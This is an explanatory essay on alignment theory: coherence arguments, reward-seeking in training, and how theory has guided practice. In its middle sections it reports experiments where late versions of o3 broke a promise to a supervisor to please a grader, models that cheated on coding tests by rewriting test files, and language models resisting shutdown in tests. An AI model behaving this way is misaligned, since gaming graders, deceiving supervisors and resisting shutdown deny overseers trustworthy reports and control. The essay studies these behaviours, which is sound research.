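Public advice doesn't help the defender in this game. In other games, an AI can help by choosing what to reveal. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. If both players know the situation, the defender wins in two of them and the attacker wins in the other two. If the AI announces the situation only when it favours the defender, the defender wins in those two and has an even chance in the others, so its overall chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The AI must know which facts favour which side, but it doesn't need to know who is asking.

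Selective advice can also backfire when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which will make a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. An AI trying to help the defender will announce when the defender is strong, which deters any attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak and launch a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff is then −3.5, so it would be better off if the AI could commit to never revealing anything.

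### Which condition to give up

Mattsson and colleagues treat their theorem as a list of options, as engineers did with the theorem about distributed computing. One option is to give slightly imperfect advice. The theorem doesn't rule out an answer that is nearly as useful to defenders and much less useful to attackers. But honest users would get worse answers, and competition pushes developers to provide better ones.

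A designer could instead relax the assumption that the AI can't tell defenders from attackers. Developers already do this when they first release a powerful model only to organizations they have vetted. An AI could also encrypt its advice so that only a known defender can read it, or ask questions that a real victim could answer easily, such as what the coworker has already done. People who pass such screening still get full help, but they give up some privacy, and honest people who can't prove who they are get shut out. Attackers can also invent experiences or behave well until they get the answer they want, so screening works only if keeping up the pretence is more trouble for them than the advice is worth.

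## Do trained models behave like the optimizers in the theorems?

Many theorems about power-seeking and shutdown describe agents that choose whatever scores highest under some goal, but a trained model can score well without having a goal. Some theorists have tried to show by argument alone that any sufficiently capable system will behave like a maximizer anyway. Others have studied what training does to a network, and in 2026 researchers tested this on versions of a commercial model.

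### The argument from exploitation

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives every outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as though it does this if its preferences meet a few conditions, including transitivity and completeness. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. According to coherence arguments, capable agents will meet these conditions because agents that don't can be exploited.

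The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers a vase to a painting, a clock to the vase, and the painting to the clock, and will pay a coin for each improvement. It starts with the painting, swaps it for the vase, then the clock, then the painting again. It now has what it started with and three fewer coins, and the trader can begin again. Such losses hurt performance, so the argument is that strong training should remove the preferences that cause them and leave a maximizer.

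That is a reasonable case against circular preferences, but completeness is harder to defend. Thornley pointed out in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't show that agents that break the conditions will lose out. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a sculpture, and adding a coin to either one doesn't change that. A trader offers the sculpture for the painting, and then offers the painting back for the sculpture and a coin. An agent that accepts both trades ends up where it started, minus a coin. It can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second trade, because the painting minus a coin is worse than the painting it gave up. The agent only has to remember its earlier choices to follow this rule, and its preferences remain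 incomplete.

Thornley's design for shutdownable agents depends on preference gaps of this kind between longer and shorter runs. If the threat of exploitation forced capable agents to close these gaps, they would lose the feature meant to stop them from tampering with the off switch.

The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the argument fails. One weakness is that an agent can avoid losses in the situations it meets without being immune to every conceivable series of offers. Training removes only the mistakes it penalizes, and few training tasks include a trader who tries to exploit the agent through a series of offers.

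Even a successful coherence argument would predict very little by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any behaviour fits some utility function. The agent with circular preferences might enjoy trading, for example. An observer has to assume that it cares about coins and ornaments to call its three coins a loss. The power-seeking theorems need similar assumptions about what an agent cares about.

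### What the training update does

Turner took a different approach in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), by looking at what reward does inside a learning algorithm. The simplest method for training a policy directly, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After the model takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, its parameters θ change as follows:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇log π(a|s)

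Here π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to that action, ∇log π(a|s) is the change in parameters that would raise this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The reward only multiplies the step, and nothing in the calculation gives the model the goal of getting reward. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of giving answer A instead of answer B, and starts at even odds. If it gives answer A and α is 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of A to 62 per cent, and a reward of 2 raises it to 73 per cent.

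A reward also has no effect unless the model takes an action that earns it. If a model could set its own reward to a million but never does so in training, the million never enters the formula. Turner concluded that reward shapes a model's habits and doesn't automatically become its goal. Later algorithms replace R with an estimate of how much better the action was than expected, and that estimate is still a multiplier.

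Some systems do search for reward directly. AIXI does so by definition. Programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go player, look ahead through possible moves and choose those that lead to the best results. Turner replied to critics who raised this example that AlphaZero's search relies on a learned network to judge positions, so the system as a whole still doesn't aim at reward itself. A critic answered that with enough search the program reaches the real ends of games, and the network's errors no longer matter. The critic has the better argument about unlimited search, but a program with a few seconds per move falls between pursuing reward itself and pursuing positions the network rates highly.

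The update rule also doesn't prevent a model from learning to pursue reward. If working out what will score well leads to higher scores, training will reinforce that reasoning. Turner's argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximizers by definition, but it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning produces them in practice.

### How traits spread in training

Biologists have a formula for a similar question. The Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. Let s be how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the text of the prompt and the output, then

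change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. For example, suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the share rises to 48 per cent. This can happen even if the reward doesn't depend on agreement with hints. In a small artificial example, Soubki and colleagues gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated with an action's quality, and training made the trait more common.

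They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. This makes sense because a guess is right a quarter of the time, so following the suggestions during training was correct at least twice as often as guessing.

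The equation tracked these changes closely, but it is an accounting identity. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation can explain an update only after it has happened.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts to forecast how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and those attempts beat the average reward by Ā, each batch of training adds an amount proportional to π × Ā to the behaviour's log-weight. Common behaviours therefore spread much faster than rare ones. If the difference in reward stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 0.1 per cent of attempts takes more than nine times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 1 per cent. When the developers compared forecasts with results across 318 training runs, they found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped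 predict the results, but that forecasts were more accurate when they also used its advantage under the reward function.

### Whether a model follows its grader

Reward-seeking is one trait that might spread this way. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, an agent that spun around for points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides against rigging a test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

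When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one code style and users favoured the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

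The researchers named two parties because a simpler version had failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a style that European law required. The model inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. When the two parties had opposing preferences, the method mostly identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

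Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

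A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
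| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader, rather than simply making it less honest. The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing. A test in which the model could benefit from falsifying records gave a similar pattern.

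The method also picked out two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by rewriting the test files. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained both models. On one measure of coding style, the first shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

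This is good evidence that something about o3 changed during training, since flaws in the documents would have affected early and late versions alike. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. In other tests, researchers looked for reasoning about graders in what the models wrote and found it about equally often in early and late versions, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

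In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. The effect may depend on how developers train a model, or the method may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

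Even the late version of o3 was not a reward-maximizer in the theorems' sense. It broke its promise 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and kept it 13 per cent of the time when it had learned the opposite. The experiment measures only how much a model's beliefs about the grader influence a choice between two actions, not whether the model plans its whole behaviour around reward.

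### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical explanation for the rise. In its account, a model can do well on a training task by using a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what the grader rewards. Training strengthens whichever is getting more reward, and some of what the model learns on one task carries over to others.

Suppose a developer spreads a fixed amount of training over 101 tasks instead of one. If local skills don't transfer, each gets about 1 per cent of the practice it would get if all the training were on its task. If a tenth of the practice at reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about graders, transfers from each task to every other, reward-seeking gets about 11 per cent on each task. Both develop more slowly than on a single task, but reward-seeking has a large relative advantage. In simulations, reward-seeking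 could start out very rare and still become dominant if there were enough tasks.

This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that improving at a task by ordinary means doesn't help the reward-seeking approach to it, an assumption *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers between tasks, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want.

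Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It splits the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. They checked it on several training set-ups and models. The o3 experiment compared stages of a single run, so it doesn't test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A test would have to vary the mix of tasks while keeping the amount of training the same.

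Training can also produce other goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tests the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It starts from the observation that such agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training conditions, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do equally well in training, and describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

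### Which theorems need a maximizer

Information bounds hold whether or not trained models behave like optimizers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what anyone can infer from behaviour, whatever produces it, and the o3 experiment is a practical case of the same difficulty. As long as o3's grader and its developers agreed, the researchers couldn't have learned which of them it was following just by watching it, so they had to intervene. Rice's theorem applies to every program, with or without goals.

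Theorems about proxies require an optimizer, but it doesn't have to be the model. Skalse and colleagues' result compares policies, regardless of how they are chosen. Best-of-n sampling selects the answer with the highest proxy score, so true reward can fall even though the language model isn't trying to raise that score. Training also selects for high scores, so these theorems are relevant to models that have no goals. Results about unlimited optimization don't carry over as directly, because training stops. After that, optimization of the proxy continues only if people keep selecting outputs or the model has learned to pursue high scores itself. The o3 results make the second possibility more realistic, because a reward-seeking model can look for scoring flaws in tasks it never saw in training.

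The evidence is mixed for the power-seeking theorems. The later versions of o3 changed their behaviour more when their beliefs about the grader changed, which resembles the retargetability that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires. But the theorem also needs an agent that can be redirected towards a larger set of options, and the experiment only let the model keep or break a promise. It also matters how far ahead the model looks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as caring only about reward for its current actions, and Redwood expects that many such systems would take little to satisfy. Such an agent has much less use for options it could exercise next year than a model that pleases its grader to protect some longer-term aim, and Højmark and colleagues' method can't tell the two apart. Redwood also expects that even the short-sighted kind would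 pose an enormous risk of loss of control if it became wildly superhuman.

The inconsistency results differ in what they assume about the agent. Arrow's theorem is about rules for combining rankings, so it does not require a maximizer. Thornley's shutdown theorems require an agent whose preferences and planning meet particular conditions, and because the coherence arguments fail, we cannot assume that training will produce one. Part of Nayebi's impossibility proof assumes an agent that values reward itself. That assumption seemed artificial for a model that had only learned useful habits, but it seems less artificial for the late version of o3. A model that values reward might also shut down reliably in tests because it expects the grader to reward compliance, and the tests would not show what it would do once it stopped expecting that.

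## What guidance these results have given in practice

Theorists hoped to help the builders of capable AI before such AI existed. AI systems can now do research that few people can do, so we can ask whether anyone has used the theorists' results.

A result gave guidance if it predicted a failure before anyone saw it, changed a method that people then used, or ruled out an approach they would otherwise have tried. Practice can resemble theory without having been guided by it. For example, developers limit how far training can move a language model, and several theorems about proxies support limiting optimization, but the developers might have got the idea from watching models produce nonsense. Dates, citations and researchers' own accounts are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, though they miss ideas that spread in conversation.

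A result's practical use also depends on whether it solves a problem or only identifies one. For example, engineers who learn that an AI might resist being switched off know what to look for, but they still need a way to prevent it.

### Methods that came before their theorems

KL penalties came from machine learning practice. In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues used one to tune networks that composed melodies, so that the networks would keep what they had learned from real music. OpenAI researchers applied the same penalty to language models in 2019. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues proved that such a penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails, which gave developers a reason to check for them. Kwa's group tested two reward models and found little sign of heavy tails.

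Impact measures also came before the theory that explains them. An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Turner devised one with two colleagues and described its origin on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. His agent gets its usual reward minus a penalty for any change in its ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing. The researchers generate those goals at random, so nobody has to list what the agent should leave alone. In one test, the shortest route to a target pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The penalty makes the agent take a slightly longer route around the box.

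The method worked in small simulated worlds, and it later worked in larger ones with only a single random goal. But Turner couldn't formally explain why preserving the ability to achieve random goals should also preserve what people care about. The experiments prompted him to look for an explanation, which led to the theorem in the first power-seeking paper.

The theorem turned Turner away from designs that maximize an objective. He said in the interview that very few objectives would lead an agent that maximizes over outcomes to choose an outcome that wasn't catastrophic, and that maximizing an objective seemed the wrong way to get the properties people want. But given his later doubts about reward-maximizing agents, this warning may apply to fewer systems than he thought.

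He had also lost confidence in impact measures for a reason that went beyond the theorem. If developers could set how much impact an AI was allowed to have, he expected competition to push each of them to raise the limit a little, until one raised it too far.

### Failures that theorists named first

Shutdown resistance is the theorists' best claim to a successful prediction. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would have a reason to keep running. Soares and colleagues published their proofs about shutdown buttons in 2015, and researchers later saw language models resist shutdown in tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and others, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites Omohundro's essay alongside recent experiments on sabotage by AI systems.

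Omohundro's argument was informal, while the theorems have more specific implications, for example about whether an agent's successors will obey the shutdown button. The shutdown tests weren't designed to check those implications. Clearer instructions also removed most of the resistance in the tests, so the resistance may have had little to do with the preferences the theorems describe.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, observes that researchers can now test hypotheses about deceptive AI that began in theoretical discussion. Theorists raised the question, and experimenters had to find out how often the deception occurs and what reduces it.

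Engineers encountered reward hacking before there was a theorem about it. Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit was picking up radio signals in 2002, twenty years before Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable. Their theorem helps explain why fixing one loophole seldom ends the problem.

Practical advice on alignment mostly cites experiments. For instance, Casper and Mindermann warn that training a model against a monitor may make the monitor less reliable, as in Google's accidental training run. Anyone who knows Goodhart's law would expect this, but Casper and Mindermann cite OpenAI's experiments as their evidence.

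### How theory and engineering separated

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. It had never promised results that engineers could use immediately. In *What just happened?*, Ngo notes that the character who stands in for Yudkowsky in the rocket dialogue keeps telling people not to look for direct links between MIRI's research and its applications. Soares did expect solutions to MIRI's problems to help people build safer AI of any design, but MIRI's leaders say the research programme didn't get that far.

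Ngo's history is mainly about a different body of theory, known as scalable oversight, which asks how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Around 2018 there were three main proposals:

- In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, developers combine many systems that imitate people into a more capable one.
- In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed with colleagues, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.
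- In recursive reward modelling, Jan Leike's proposal, AI assistants help people evaluate the next system.

Christiano, Irving and Leike then worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo writes that whatever merits the proposals had were "immediately decoupled" from this engineering work. For example, Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on imitation being safe, but later papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. The three researchers justified human feedback as a first step towards overseeing stronger systems, and Ngo thinks the next step was mostly never taken. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

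Companies had good reason to train models with human feedback even without any theory of oversight. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Ngo is arguing against a community he belonged to, whose members he thinks deceived themselves about their motives. Christiano has defended the work, and argues that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success. That dispute is about whether the research sped up AI. Other theorists give a similar account of whether theory shaped the engineering. Irving co-founded Sequent, later renamed Resolution, which launched in June 2026. Its founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They had a reason to stress this because they were raising money for a bigger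 organization, but they would also have known of any clear exception.

Engineers who start from theory run into obstacles the theory didn't predict. Africa (2026) reports in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that Google DeepMind's work on debate has gone slowly despite a strong team. One unexpected difficulty was that jury members' judgements were too alike, so adding more members helped less than it should have.

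### Company rules on human oversight

Casper and Mindermann describe publishing a "constitution" or specification of how models should behave as an emerging best practice for developers. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, first when its aims conflict. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown.

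These rules address the same concern as research on corrigibility, but that is only weak evidence that the theory influenced them. People have long wanted machines to have off switches, and a company could write such a rule without knowing the theory.

Microsoft's ranking also resembles the one in Nayebi's design. But Nayebi's guarantee depends on numerical weights, and a model that learns from a written document has no such weights for anyone to inspect. Developers can use the theory's order of priorities, but the proof doesn't apply to a model trained this way.

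The theorems could help people who write rules for AI models see what a rule leaves out. For example, a rule that a model must accept every shutdown request would still allow it to persuade its operators never to make one, or to build other agents that ignore such requests. Soares and colleagues' list of requirements covers both behaviors.

### Theory in current research priorities

The Singapore Consensus gives theory a modest role. Most of its priorities are experimental or practical, such as designing tests that models can't recognize as tests, making safeguards harder to remove, and monitoring agents after release. Casper and Mindermann think developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, without new theorems or experiments.

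The part on specifying what a system should do draws most visibly on theory. Casper and Mindermann say this problem has fundamental limits, whether one person or many are involved. They suggest "assistance games", a family of models that includes the off-switch game, as a way for a system to learn a user's goals while remaining uncertain about them. For cases where people disagree, Casper and Mindermann cite *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which starts from the literature that followed Arrow's theorem, and they point to voting as a method people already accept. This comes close to using an impossibility result as a design constraint, because they give up on satisfying everyone and look for a procedure that people will regard as fair.

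On formal verification, they say researchers can't yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. They attribute this to current models and methods, not to Rice's theorem, and they want the work to continue. Their position is consistent with the theorem.

Casper and Mindermann also recommend matching a system's intelligence to its task, since people often use a very capable model for a simple question. Their reasons are ordinary risk management and avoiding waste. Marklund and colleagues' result about agents with limited capabilities supports the same advice.

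Theorems about goals have had little practical use, partly because an engineer can't apply a theorem about agents with a certain kind of preference without knowing whether the model has preferences of that kind. Casper and Mindermann write that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, and that alignment research therefore deals mostly with behaviour.

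Some public funders expect more from theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes that impossibility results and early indicators of failure will make alignment problems more tractable. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from ARIA, another British government body, describes tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work.

### When AI can do the proofs

MIRI planned to develop the theory before capable systems existed. It is too late for that, but capable systems can now help with the theory. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, calls it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the world. Others took the proof as a bad sign, because models that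 can do this may soon also speed up AI research. Snider agrees that little time may be left, but doesn't think this makes a catastrophe more likely.

Carlsmith argued in 2025 that AI can most easily take over the alignment research that people can check. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train a model on that judgement, or at least notice when the model goes wrong. He distinguishes work that raises a measurable score, ordinary science, and conceptual work, which people can test only by thinking and arguing. Mathematics is relatively checkable, since people have long been fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith would automate the checkable research first, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest.

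There is already evidence for the first half of this plan. Anthropic gave automated researchers ten known alignment failures to reduce. Each researcher read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, and repeated this many times to improve the model's scores on safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that such scores are only proxies for what a model does in real use, and that the gains might not last through extensive further training.

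Resolution has tried something similar with theory. Its agents translated a proof of the resolution of singularities into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). Heisuke Hironaka proved this geometry theorem in 1964. It concerns replacing shapes that have sharp points or crossings with smooth ones, and Resolution needs it for a theory of how neural networks learn. A researcher and some agents wrote a 112-page plan, and other agents carried it out in about a week, producing some 600,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of the learning theory.

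Few alignment groups had the resources for this work when people had to do it by hand. But the theorem was already sixty years old, and the project gave theorists a tool. The project will count as guidance when someone trains a model differently because of it.

The general argument for automating theory in Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is that theorists can check their work against more sources of truth than researchers who only try to raise a score.

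### Choosing what to prove

Some open questions in alignment theory look precise enough that a model could settle them and a computer could check the answers. Qiu, for example, proved that certain voting mechanisms are possible for at least one set of available outcomes, and left open whether they are possible for every such set. Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others isn't yet precise enough, because somebody must first define "at the expense of others".

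According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, the one thing a proof checker can't guarantee is that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Suppose a theorist defines an agent as safe to shut down if it stops whenever someone presses its button. An agent that welds a steel plate over the button meets this definition because nobody can press it, so a proof checker would accept a proof that the agent is safe to shut down.

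Mistakes in definitions are often subtle. Turner's impact measure compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that opens a door to leave a house, letting in wind that will break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would save the vase, but the measure would penalize this as a change, so the agent leaves the door open. Turner said he didn't know how to fix this without losing the benefits of the definition.

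Mathematicians know how much depends on the choice of definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis says that solving a classical problem permanently raised his standing, but that he was a much better mathematician when he devised the definitions behind some of his work. Sequent's founders likewise suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Africa thinks this is where most alignment research gets stuck. Three of the five research agendas he considered said they hadn't found the right precise questions. In March 2026 he made these forecasts:

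| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear plan | Proving a lemma when the strategy is known | Nearly all automated within 6 to 12 months, with mathematics perhaps 6 to 12 months behind |
| Open-ended technical work | Proving a new property of a debate protocol | Partly automated, but more slowly in theory than in machine learning |
| Making a concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | People perhaps twice as productive, but no big change within 18 months |
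| Judging what matters | Deciding which threats the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eight months later, sooner than this timetable would suggest for a task far harder than proving a routine lemma. That is a reason to be less confident in the forecast about definitions too. Africa himself says that better tools for deriving testable predictions from a definition could change that forecast, and that what people call research taste might turn out to be something a machine can search for.

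Proofs that are easy to produce carry a risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) classes proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, because experts agree on whether it has succeeded. It classes judging whether a measure is informative about alignment as a "fuzzy" task, on which people's judgement may be consistently wrong. If developers train AI systems that do research to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. Theorems about proxies would lead us to expect this failure, since approval is a proxy for being right.

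Bowkis and colleagues also worry about evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose a safety assessment relies on five theorems, and each has a 10 per cent chance of using a definition that misses the real danger. If the definitions fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five theorems use the same definition, the chance is 1 in 10, and proving more theorems from that definition wouldn't lower it.

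Sequent's founders accept part of this. They call a proof "worth a thousand experiments" as a filter for automated research. But they add that their theories will describe simplified systems, so an experiment could still add confidence after a formal proof, and a result would have to pass both tests.

An AI model could also help test a proposed definition by searching for agents that meet it in ways nobody would accept, such as the one with the steel plate. Nobody can prove that a definition captures what people care about, but one such example can show that it doesn't, and people can usually recognize one when they see it. If the model finds none, the definition may be good, or the model may have missed the same thing as the people who wrote it.
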